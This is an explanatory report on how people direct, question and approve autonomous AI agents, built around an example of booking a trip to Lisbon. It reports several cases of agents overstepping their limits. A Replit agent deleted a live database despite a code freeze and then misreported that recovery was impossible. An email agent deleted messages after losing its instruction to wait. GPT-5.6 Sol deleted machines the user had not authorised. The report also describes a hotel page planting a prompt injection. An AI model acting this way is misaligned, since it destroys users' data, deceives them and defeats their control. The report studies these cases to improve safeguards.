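# How people instruct, question and approve autonomous agents that act for them

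## Operators, agents and the exchanges between them

An autonomous agent is a computer system that carries out a task in several steps by acting on other systems. It can search websites, edit files, send messages and pay for things. The agents in wide use today run on language models, so a person can direct them in ordinary sentences. The *operator* is the person who directs the agent and for whom it acts. The operator gives an instruction, and the agent may ask what it means, propose a plan, request approval for a particular step and afterwards report what it did. An operator who isn't watching every action relies mainly on these exchanges to direct the agent.

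Computer scientists also use "agent" more loosely. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook applies the word to anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) narrows it to software that contains one or more AI models and takes actions within an environment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, required systems, among other conditions, to be able to reliably make at least three tool calls on their own. A *tool call* is one request by the agent to act outside itself, such as by running a command or sending an email.

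When an agent acts on an operator's behalf, the operator bears the consequences. If the agent books a flight, the airline charges the operator's card, and if it sends an email, the recipient treats the message as the operator's word. When a chatbot recommends a flight, the reader still has to buy it, so a bad recommendation does no harm until someone follows it. Staufer and colleagues similarly note that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, while agents can cause it directly.

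Such agents are now consumer products. OpenAI's dots, which are personal agents inside ChatGPT, first appeared in September 2026. OpenAI says they can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). In December the company extended them to Plus subscribers. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published by OpenAI, describes a dot that detects a price cut on a television its user has just bought and starts a refund request "once you approve". Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Plus subscribers in the United States also gained Wallet, a feature that completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval.

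### A conference trip for under £900

Suppose an operator tells an agent to book a trip to a conference in Lisbon for under £900 and to let the organisers know the arrival time. It is unclear whether the £900 limit applies to the flights or the whole trip, so the agent asks. The operator answers that it has to cover the flights and three nights in a hotel.

The agent then plans to search for packages, choose the cheapest one that arrives before the opening session, pay with the stored card, and write to the organisers. The operator reads the plan and leaves it unchanged. The agent loads fare pages and compares hotels in several dozen tool calls, none of which costs anything. It chooses a non-refundable package at £846 and stops. The operator sees the flights, the hotel, the price and the refund terms, and accepts. The agent pays, drafts an email to the organisers, and stops again. The operator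 deletes a sentence that names the hotel, then lets the agent send the email. Finally, the agent reports what it bought, the price, and what it told the organisers.

Two of those tool calls, the purchase and the email, are *consequential actions*, meaning that they affect people, money, data or accounts and are difficult or impossible to undo. If the dates are wrong, the £846 is lost. The organisers may send a driver or rearrange a session because of the email, and sending a correction would not take it back. The email also reaches people who never chose to deal with an agent and may not know that they are. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 products they studied had no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI is involved.

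Each of the two stops was a *confirmation*, a pause in which the operator sees a proposed action and accepts, changes or rejects it. A *checkpoint* is a point in a long task when the operator reviews the work so far. If the agent had stopped to show a shortlist after an hour of searching, that would have been a checkpoint, with no particular action for the operator to decide on.

If the agent in the example had asked before paying but sent the email without asking, its *confirmation recall*, the share of actions needing confirmation for which it asked, would have been one half. Other measures describe the reviewer of the agent's proposals, which may be the operator or a *permission checker*, a separate automatic system that allows or blocks actions in the operator's place. An operator's attention can decline after repeated, mostly harmless requests (*approval fatigue*). A reviewer who sees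 ten wrong or dangerous bookings and stops seven has a *catch rate* of 70%. If the same reviewer also stops two of forty bookings that the operator had permitted, the *false-block rate* is 5%. Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer, because one who blocks every booking has a catch rate of 100% but also a false-block rate of 100%. *Calibrated trust* is reliance on an agent that matches how reliable it is for the task at hand. An operator might reasonably let the agent search for fares unsupervised but still read every email before it is sent.

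### Instruction, permission and confirmation

An operator who asks an agent to book a trip for under £900 has agreed to a description, before seeing any particular booking. Many bookings fit that description, including one that leaves at five in the morning from an airport two hours away. The agent therefore asks for confirmation before paying, so that the operator can see the details of the booking it has found. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue more generally that users cannot specify every permission in advance, because new sub-goals emerge while an agent works and the world changes around it.

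An instruction names an outcome, while a permission sets what the agent may use or act on to achieve it. The permissions for a task make up its *authorisation scope*, the set of actions and targets that the operator has permitted. For the trip, this might be one card, up to £900, and messages to the organisers' address. The scope is often wider than the instruction requires, for example because the operator connected a whole mailbox months ago for another purpose. The agent can then write to the operator's employer, though nobody told it to. The scope can also be too narrow. An operator who says "book it" without giving the agent any means of payment has given an instruction without the permission needed to carry it out, so the agent can only come back and ask.

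Permissions and written instructions also differ in how they are enforced. Software outside the language model can enforce a permission. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets an agent read files in one project folder, which a program can check at every file access without interpretation. A written instruction works only as far as the model follows it, and hostile text on a web page can lead the model to do something else. A card with a £900 limit is therefore a much stronger safeguard than an instruction to spend no more than £900. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database (the live data that a service runs on). Wang and colleagues trace the incident to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work, although the task did not require it.

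Products offer these mechanisms as separate features. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agents as of April 2026. Of these, 16 let users configure the scope, 15 ask for approval while the task runs, and 14 let users write standing rules, which are instructions that outlast a single task. At least 12 of the agents must therefore combine two or more of the mechanisms.

An operator who clicks "always allow" on a purchase confirms that booking and permits later ones with the same click. Wang and colleagues call the result scope creep and say that such clicks only ever widen what the agent may do, while the products offer no principled way to narrow it again. A plain "yes" should cover only the purchase in question. If the operator accepts a package at £940 because the flights are good, the £900 ceiling should still apply to the next trip.

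### Consent and veto

Engineers were dividing decisions between people and computers long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles. No machine at the time could do such work alone, so they laid out ten intermediate arrangements. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) gives the condensed list that most later writers use. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a complete set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human objects within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts first. It always tells the human afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, only if it decides to at level 9, and not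 at all at level 10.

The original scale was more detailed. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes it as three pages long, with separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does. It broke each arrangement into steps such as requesting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human. The scale's own title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and the Lisbon trip contains dozens of those. The agent can work at level 10 when it picks which hotel page to load next and at level 5 when it pays, so a single level can't describe the whole agent.

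Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form an ordered scale. Even a computer that only fetches the options can have a good deal of control over the decision if it can filter them and the person has no other way to see what exists. For example, an operator who chooses between three packages is choosing only among those the agent let through.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the scheme in 2000. They distinguished four kinds of work that a machine can take over (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and let each have its own level of automation. That suits the trip better, because the search is nearly automatic while the person keeps close control of the purchase. Johnson and colleagues thought the revision still left out how the human's part and the machine's part depend on each other. The National Research Council had already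 separated information from decisions in 1998, and it added that the more uncertain and risky a decision is, the less it should be automated. Its example of something safe to automate was handing an aircraft over to another controller, which has predictable results. An instruction sent to a pilot is less safe to automate, since the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for confirmations. Aviation researchers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. If the operator doesn't respond, the agent does nothing under consent but goes ahead under exception, so an operator who falls asleep could wake up with a non-refundable trip. Management by exception therefore works only if the person has time to object and a means of doing so. In Sheridan and Verplank's wording of level 6, the computer informs the human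 "in plenty of time to stop it", but Johnson and colleagues point out that the original table contains no stop function.

*Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred management by consent and most often cited control as the reason. High time pressure, high workload and low task criticality moved them towards management by exception. This is easy to defend when the task is not critical. It is harder to defend under time pressure or high workload, because a busy pilot is presumably also the most likely to miss the moment for a veto, and 78.2% of the respondents said that automation had surprised them at some point. These are the stated preferences of trained professionals and may not apply to someone booking a hotel on a phone.

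### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. They name each of their five levels of autonomy after the role left to the user. The last column of the table below applies these levels to the Lisbon trip.

| Level | User's role | What the agent asks for | The trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | A go-ahead for any help it suggests; otherwise it waits for a request | The user searches and pays; the agent compares two fares on request |
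| 2 | Collaborator | Edits to a shared plan, a division of the work, help with obstacles | The user picks flights while the agent looks for hotels |
| 3 | Consultant | Preferences, expert knowledge, feedback on its plan and results | The agent asks whether an early start is worth a £60 saving, and asks again before paying |
| 4 | Approver | Sign-off on consequential actions, passwords, a way past failures | The agent picks the package and asks for a yes or no |
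| 5 | Observer | Nothing | The agent buys and emails; the user can read the log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference between a consultant (level 3) and an approver (level 4) with an agent that is writing a research report. At level 3, the agent may ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4, it has already picked a format and asks only whether the user accepts it, offering alternatives if the user declines. The user also has fewer means of control at higher levels. A collaborator can edit the agent's work directly or take it over at any moment, a consultant can pause the agent and request changes, and an observer has only an emergency switch that stops everything. The trip described above mixes levels 3 and 4, because the agent consulted the operator about the budget and then sought approval for two finished proposals. Management by exception does not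 clearly fit any of the five roles.

Feng and colleagues use the same model, tools, environment and request in all five versions of their example. They argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since even a very able agent can ask before every step. They concede that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They defend it mainly where a user's intervention would make the result worse or where a closed environment contains the consequences, and a purchase with a real card meets neither condition.

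They use "operator" only for the user at level 1, who plans and drives the work. This report uses it for whoever directs the agent in any of the five roles, so an "observer" in their sense is still an operator. Their "user" may also be another AI system that issues the request. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents their scale alongside an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role instead, with the AI as consultant at level 2 and collaborator at level 3. The later scale applies the same two terms to the user, in reverse order.

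The levels have caught on nonetheless. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to sort companies' in-house agents by risk, with stricter governance at higher levels. Staufer and colleagues used them to classify products on sale at the end of 2025: chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3, browser agents at 4 to 5, and business agents, once deployed, often at 3 to 5. Perplexity's browser agent Comet proceeded on its own once a user had started it, while ChatGPT Agent asked for approval at steps such as checkout. ChatGPT Agent also operated at more than one level, since the same chat window handled idle questions at level 1 and actions on websites at level 4. Staufer and colleagues warn that users of such a window may not anticipate which requests will trigger real-world actions.

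## Giving instructions and settling what they leave open

The request for a trip to Lisbon didn't rule out a nine-hour layover, a hotel an hour from the venue, or an email copied to the operator's manager. People leave out limits like these because they seem too obvious to mention or haven't come to mind. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found that of 143 out-of-scope actions that coding agents proposed, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. An agent can therefore follow the request and still exceed its authorisation scope. Unless the operator supplies the missing limits in advance, the agent has to notice the gap and ask.

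### Writing the limits down

An operator can add a scope statement to the request, specifying what the agent may use and whom or what it may affect. For the trip, it might read "pay with the blue card only, for one traveller, and write to nobody but the organisers". This works better than a list of approved actions because the operator can't predict which of several dozen tool calls the search will need, but the operator has to write a new statement for every task.

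Standing rules avoid the repetition. A deny rule such as "never write to my employer" permits every other address, including any the operator forgot about. An allow rule forbids everything it doesn't mention, so the agent stops whenever it meets something the operator didn't foresee. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that uses an allow rule for websites. The operator lists the sites the agent may visit and must approve any other. Products differ in their default settings. Wang and colleagues contrast Aider, a coding agent that ships without a sandbox (an enclosure that restricts what a program can reach), with OpenAI's Codex, which runs in a container without network access. They regard Aider's default as frictionless but prone to incidents, and Codex's as safe but obstructive.

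Claude Code and Cursor, two coding agents, read standing rules from a text file written in ordinary language. Only the model enforces these rules, which Wang and colleagues liken to asking the agent to promise to behave. A separate program can check rules written in a formal language, but few operators can write such rules. A language model can draft them instead, though AgentSpec, a system that works this way, produced only about 71% of the necessary rules. Some limits are hard to express as rules. For example, a program can easily recognise files ending in ".tmp" in a project folder, but it can't tell whether somebody still needs them.

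An operator who sets a spending cap has to decide whether it applies to each payment, each task or each month, and whether it includes baggage fees. Suppose the operator's card permits single payments of up to £900, and the booking site hangs just after the agent has paid £846. If the agent pays again, each payment is within the cap, but the total is £1,692. A £900 cap on the whole task would stop the second payment, though neither cap would stop the agent from buying a package for the wrong week.

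### Agreeing on a plan before the work starts

A plan shows the operator how the agent has interpreted the request while it is still easy to change course. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a Surface laptop charger. The agent might reasonably plan to look on Amazon, but the operator knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official one. A clarifying question about the request's meaning would not have revealed this, because the request was clear enough.

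In Magentic-UI, a lead component called the Orchestrator first checks whether the request is clear and asks a targeted question if it isn't. It then writes a plan as steps in ordinary language. The operator can keep editing the steps, typing corrections or asking for new versions, and nothing runs until they accept the plan. If the Orchestrator later determines that the plan isn't working, it drafts another, which the operator must also approve. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as computer programs, which would have been more flexible but harder for operators to understand. However, a plain-language step such as "choose a suitable package" leaves "suitable" as undefined as it was in the request.

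Twelve people tried the system for an hour. Many edited the plan before accepting it, usually to add their own preferences. One participant admitted to being lenient with the plans because they didn't know exactly how the system worked, and three complained that it hadn't incorporated their changes. An accepted plan is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the operator may not have understood it and the agent may not follow it.

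Mozannar and colleagues also ran 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web and working with files. The system completed 30.3% of them alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about each task. It asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. Some of the gain had little to do with clearer instructions, because the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks.

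Cocoa, a document editor for scientific researchers, lets users change the plan while the work goes on. Each step is assigned to either the agent or the researcher, and the agent pauses when it reaches a step that isn't its own. Assigning steps is also a way to set limits. An operator who takes over the step "pay for the package" withholds permission to pay without writing a rule. In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) asked 16 researchers to work on questions from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with a chat window that used the same underlying agent. The participants found Cocoa easier to steer (a median rating of 4 out of 5, against 3) and about as easy to use. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and reassigned 15. In the laboratory, most of them gave every step to the agent. Seven later used Cocoa for a week on live projects, and they kept more of the strategic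 decisions and close reading for themselves.

Some of the edits came only after the first results. One researcher saw which papers the agent had found, reran the search for their preferred venues, and then changed the rest of the plan. The same could happen with the trip if every package under £900 left at dawn. The operator might realise they dislike early flights only when they see the fares, so they need a way to reopen discussion of an agreed plan.

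### Whose words count as instructions

An agent that books a trip reads far more text from strangers than from its operator. Any fare page, hotel review or reply from the organisers may contain a command, and the language model receives it as text alongside the operator's request. For example, a hotel page could include a command for AI assistants to choose the premium room. Attackers plant such commands, a technique security researchers call prompt injection.

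The usual principle is that the operator directs the agent, within the limits its provider sets, and anything the agent reads counts only as information. On this principle, the line on the hotel page is evidence that the hotel would like to sell its premium rooms and gives the agent no reason to book one.

Operators sometimes blur the distinction themselves. Wang and colleagues give the example of "read the file and follow its instructions", which gives the operator's authority to whoever wrote the file. The operator may want this. Someone who says "give the organisers whatever they need for registration" has let the organisers ask for an arrival time or dietary requirements. The organisers still can't raise the budget or request copies of unrelated emails, because the operator delegated only a registration form. If they ask for more, the agent should check with the operator.

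Researchers have proposed that users label their data by how much they trust its source, so that software can decide which text may influence which actions. Wang and colleagues found eight papers on this kind of labelling, but none of the 21 products they examined offered it. They attribute this more to the unfamiliar concept than to the effort involved, since people don't usually think about where their data came from. The products instead use scope settings and approvals to limit the damage when a model treats text from a stranger as an instruction.

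### Checking that the instruction was understood

In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described grounding, which is how two people establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. One person presents something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it, for example by nodding, making a remark that fits, or continuing to pay attention. If the evidence suggests a misunderstanding, they repair it before moving on. How much evidence they need depends on the purpose, so a murmur is enough when one person is telling an anecdote but not when they are giving a card number.

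Clark and Brennan also held that people try to minimise their joint effort. A speaker often offers a rough version and lets the listener ask about the rest, because that is less work for the pair than composing a perfect sentence alone. On this view, a vague request isn't careless, because the operator expects the agent to reply to it. An agent that starts work without showing how it understood the request leaves out that reply.

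Designers of telephone booking systems had to build this second half deliberately, because speech recognition made so many mistakes. They used "confirmation" to mean checking what the caller had said, not approving an action. With explicit confirmation, the system asks "You want to fly to Lisbon, is that right?" and waits. With implicit confirmation, it includes what it recognised in the next question, such as "What day do you want to fly to Lisbon?" This saves a turn when the recognition is correct, but when it is wrong, the caller has to notice the error and interrupt to correct it. A common compromise was to confirm explicitly when the recogniser's confidence was low and implicitly when it was high.

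Air traffic control uses a stricter form of confirmation. A pilot who receives a clearance repeats its safety-critical parts, such as the altitude, heading or runway, and the controller listens for differences and corrects them. A bare "roger" isn't enough, since it shows only that the pilot heard something. This readback can still fail, because the controller may hear the expected words instead of the actual ones, or the pilot may correctly repeat a mistaken instruction.

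An agent can also read back the Lisbon request. If it says "I'll keep flights plus three hotel nights under £900 in total", the operator can see at once whether it has understood the limit correctly, which repeating "under £900" would not show. Unlike a pilot's readback, the agent's statement doesn't guarantee that it will still act on that understanding several dozen tool calls later.

### When a question is worth asking

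Every question takes some of the operator's attention, so an agent needs a way to choose between asking and getting on with the work. Decision theory offers a rule: ask when the expected gain from knowing the answer exceeds the cost of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the operator might want and a value to each action it might take. Acting now is worth V(b), the expected value of the best action under its present beliefs b. For a question q, the agent considers each possible answer y, works out the best action it could take after hearing it, and weights the results by how likely each answer is:

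VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(b after y) − V(b)

The agent asks a question q if the value of the information it would provide, VoI(q), is greater than the penalty c for asking. If no question passes this test, the agent acts.

The £900 limit could apply to the whole trip or only to the flights. Suppose the agent has found the package at £846 and a more comfortable trip at £1,250, whose flights alone cost less than £900. The table uses invented figures to show how much each booking is worth to the operator, in pounds.

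| Booking | If £900 covers everything | If £900 covers only the flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Package at £846 | 100 | 60 |
| Comfortable trip at £1,250 | −300 | 100 |

If the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that £900 covers everything, the package has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = £88, and the comfortable trip has one of 0.7 × (−300) + 0.3 × 100 = −£180. Without asking, the agent would book the package. If it asks, it can choose the right booking under either answer and get £100, so the answer is worth £12.

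The answer is worth only that much because the agent, being uncertain, would have booked the package anyway, so it was never going to leave the operator £400 worse off by booking the expensive trip by mistake. Asking only saves the operator from a plainer hotel than they were willing to pay for. If answering costs the operator £2 worth of attention, the agent should ask. If the operator is on stage giving a talk and an interruption would cost £15, it should book the package. At 95% confidence the answer is worth 0.05 × 40 = £2, which is no more than the attention it costs, so asking gains nothing. A question about window or aisle seats has no value at this stage if the agent would book the same package either way, however strongly the operator feels about seats.

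A simpler rule is to ask whenever the agent's confidence falls below some threshold, but that gives a doubt about seats the same weight as a doubt about £350. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches in guessing games, medical diagnosis, online shopping and a task where the agent recommends one of three flights after seeing five earlier choices. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The language model estimated the probabilities and generated the user's likely replies, so the calculation's accuracy depends on both.

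In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measure the value of a missing fact without using probabilities. They compare how much each plan could lose if the fact holds and if it doesn't, then choose the safest plan, the one whose larger loss is smallest. That loss is the fact's regret. For the trip, the safest plan is the package, which falls £40 short if the budget covers only the flights, so the regret is £40 (Tang and colleagues scale it to lie between 0 and 1). Multiplying £40 by the 30% chance of that case gives the same £12.

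One of their tasks shows why the size of an error is a poor guide to what an agent should ask. A sweet factory's records contain outdated prices for two syrups, and both of the true prices reduce the profit. Correcting the maltose price changes the best blend, but correcting the glucose price does not, so there is no benefit in asking about glucose. The value of a question can also depend on earlier answers. In a transport task, an early return time for one vehicle had a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knew only the records, and 0.007 for one that already knew all the other hidden facts. A list of questions fixed at the start would therefore become outdated as the agent received answers.

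Less is known about how much effort an agent's questions demand from users. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) score each question from one to three points, and add points if it is hard to read or if the agent could have found the answer elsewhere. Human annotators compared conversations that contained the same number of questions. When they saw a difference in effort, they agreed with the score about which conversation demanded more in 75% of cases. Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users. Limiting an agent to one to three discretionary questions lowered the score by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward. Agents could still ask for any confirmations that the task's rules required.

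They also tried a gate adapted from Dong and colleagues' rule, which compared a question's estimated information gain with a threshold. On the customer-service tasks, attention use was 30.7 on a 100-point scale with the gate, 29.5 with no restriction, and 24.9 with a plain instruction to ask sparingly. The adapted gate scored information rather than its effect on the final decision, so this isn't a clean test of the original rule. It does suggest that calculating correctly helps little when the model's estimates are poor.

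### Whether agents notice what is missing

An agent has to notice a gap in its instructions before it can consider whether to ask about it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to remove the details from 500 real reports of software problems. Six models tried to fix the problems with the full report, with the shortened one, or with the shortened one and a simulated user who had the full report. In the last condition, the prompt required the models to ask questions, and all six solved significantly more problems than with the shortened report alone, with improvements of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report performance, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

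The models did much worse when they had to decide whether to ask. In a second test, they received either the full or the stripped report, and the prompt only invited questions if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the stripped reports and asked unnecessary ones on 8% of the full reports. A prompt that stressed the importance of questions reduced these figures to 18% and 3%, the best result of any model. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. DeepSeek-v2 asked less often as the prompts encouraged questions more strongly, and Llama, with moderate encouragement, asked questions on 95% of the full reports. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) also found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompting alone made models either ask every time or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information.

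Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there, so it gained about as much information from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. DeepSeek-v2 wasted questions on implementation details that the person reporting a problem wouldn't know. For the trip, the agent should look up the opening session on the conference website and ask the operator about the budget.

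Other gaps appear only once the work is under way. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five such gaps in each of 300 coding and database tasks. A database question might ask for "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The agent had a tool for asking a simulated human, who answered only questions that targeted one of the gaps. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

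| Model | Database, all information given | Database, agent must ask | Coding, all information given | Coding, agent must ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The test is severe because an agent has to close every gap in a task, and Trinh and colleagues removed gaps that a model could guess its way past. If an agent had an 80% chance of closing each of four gaps, it would solve only about 41% of the tasks. Even so, the models failed to ask about many gaps. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%. When Claude could read the task description but not the database, it asked about only 11%. Asking questions or agreeing on a plan before the start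 would therefore have missed most of these gaps. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with rewards for relevant questions, and it improved at both asking questions and solving tasks, including in the domain where it had not trained.

More recent models still have trouble telling important questions from unimportant ones. Tang and colleagues built 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, in which a simulated operator knew facts that the records lacked. Many of the facts that changed the best plan were paired with a fact that sounded just as important but didn't change it. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the irrelevant facts paired with them. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four models tested, planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, but in 58% of the tasks the first plan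 it submitted couldn't be carried out. On most of the larger tasks, it asked 11 questions on average and learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

Asking was harder in the experiment than it would be in an office, because the operator answered only questions about specific objects. The question "any other constraints?" went unanswered, though a real dispatcher might well have mentioned the driver who has to be back by ten.

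*PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits, reports a similar result. On information tasks, where users most often left requirements out, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Across all models and tasks, 24% of the 609 questions concerned something the user had omitted, and 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated.

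### Late questions and incomplete answers

An agent can also ask a good question too late for the answer to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prevented agents from asking questions and instead gave them the missing information at set points in the work. On one set of tasks, agents that never received a missing detail of the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. The rate was 78% when they received it 10% of the way through and 50% when they received it 30% of the way through. By 70% of the way through, the information no longer helped.

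Supplying missing input, such as which data source to use, had a smaller initial benefit, but the benefit faded more slowly. Agents succeeded 46% of the time when they got the information early, 36% when they got it halfway through and 33% without it. On a set of coding tasks, supplying a missing rule or threshold still helped near the end. The samples are small, with 5 to 28 combinations of task and model for each kind of information in the first set, so the order matters more than the exact percentages.

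Gulati and colleagues then let three models ask questions when they chose. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Both averages are well past the point where an answer about the goal would have helped most. In the Lisbon case, the agent should ask what the £900 covers before it opens any fare pages.

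The answers in most of these experiments came from language models, which give information more readily than people do. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions and compared them with a standard simulated user. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated user's replies. The effect on the outcome was modest. After revisions, 7.6% of the plans agents made with people were still infeasible, compared with 6.1% of those made with the simulated user. An agent that is told only "no, that's wrong" can often recover, but it has to ask what is wrong instead of guessing again.

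### Limits that did not hold

Agents sometimes break limits that the operator has stated clearly. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database while working for Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was documenting his attempt to build an application with the agent. Lemkin had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

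Repeating the instruction more often would probably not have helped, since the agent already had it and was still able to violate it. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to the agent's write access, and without that access the freeze would have held whatever the model did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss without touching the code, which would let users enforce a freeze through a setting instead of relying on the agent to obey a request.

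In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, while it was sorting her email. By her own account, she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its earlier conversation to make room, and the compressed version left out her instruction to wait. The agent began deleting messages. She ordered it to stop from her phone, but this had no effect, and she had to run to the computer to halt it.

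In this case, the agent no longer had the text of the limit, so better storage would have helped. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent that keeps the operator's first request and every later reply word for word, in a record that the model can add to but not rewrite. The agent keeps its own findings in a separate summary, which it revises as it works. They designed this system to prevent repeated questions, but the record would also preserve an instruction to wait.

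Permission to read and label messages but not delete them would have been safer still, because the limit would have held even after the agent forgot it. A stop control outside the conversation would have let Yue halt the agent from her phone.

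## Deciding which actions need confirmation

Summer Yue told her agent to suggest what to do with each message in her inbox, then wait for her approval. That rule is sensible for clearing out email, but on the Lisbon trip it would mean approving several dozen page loads to reach the two actions that matter. An agent therefore needs some way to tell which actions need confirmation.

### What makes an action worth a pause

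Whether an action needs confirmation depends most obviously on how much harm it could do. Booking a package for the wrong week costs the operator £846, while a badly chosen seat makes them uncomfortable for a few hours. How easily the operator can undo the action matters almost as much, since a mistake that takes a minute to fix is hardly worth interrupting someone to prevent.

People can undo an agent's mistake only if they notice it. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) is the safety report for its browser agent, Operator. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI tested the agent on 100 everyday tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong item in a food order, and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The reminder would take seconds to correct,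 but the person relying on it has no reason to check it until after they have missed a dose.

Part of the harm from the misdirected email falls on people other than the operator. An operator can risk their own money, but they can't accept a risk on behalf of a colleague whose salary is in the attachment. Effects on third parties are therefore a reason for the agent to pause for confirmation even when the operator has little to lose. The pause protects the colleague only if the operator is willing to check the email before approving it.

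An action can also need confirmation because it is very different from what the operator asked for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model, to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1 to 3. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped the processes running on them and removed working copies of code, and later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone. The model should have asked before changing the target. A rule requiring confirmation before any deletion might not have helped, because the user had already agreed to deletions.

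Harm, reversibility and effects on others determine how bad a mistake would be. Distance from the request mainly affects how likely it is.

### Four tiers in OpenAI's Operator

OpenAI graded tasks and actions by how much they could harm the user or others and how easily someone could reverse that harm. The resulting policy has four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
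| Proceed | Searching for shoes, opening the checkout page | Acts without pausing |
| Confirm | Completing a purchase, sending an email, deleting a calendar event | Stops and asks for a yes |
| Supervise ("watch mode") | Working on an email site | Pauses when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page |
| Refuse | Banking transactions, buying or selling shares | Declines the task |

Watch mode suits settings where almost any step could cause harm. An agent in a mailbox might expose something sensitive while searching, quoting or forwarding, so there may be no single action to approve. But the software can only detect whether the user is present, not whether they are paying attention.

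OpenAI intends the agent to refuse top-tier tasks even if the user approves them. OpenAI found that the agent refused 94% of such tasks in a synthetic test set. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers the product that followed six months later. That product refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, compared with 92% and 98% for two versions of Operator. If the agent fails to refuse a task, the user has to rely on the safeguards in the lower tiers.

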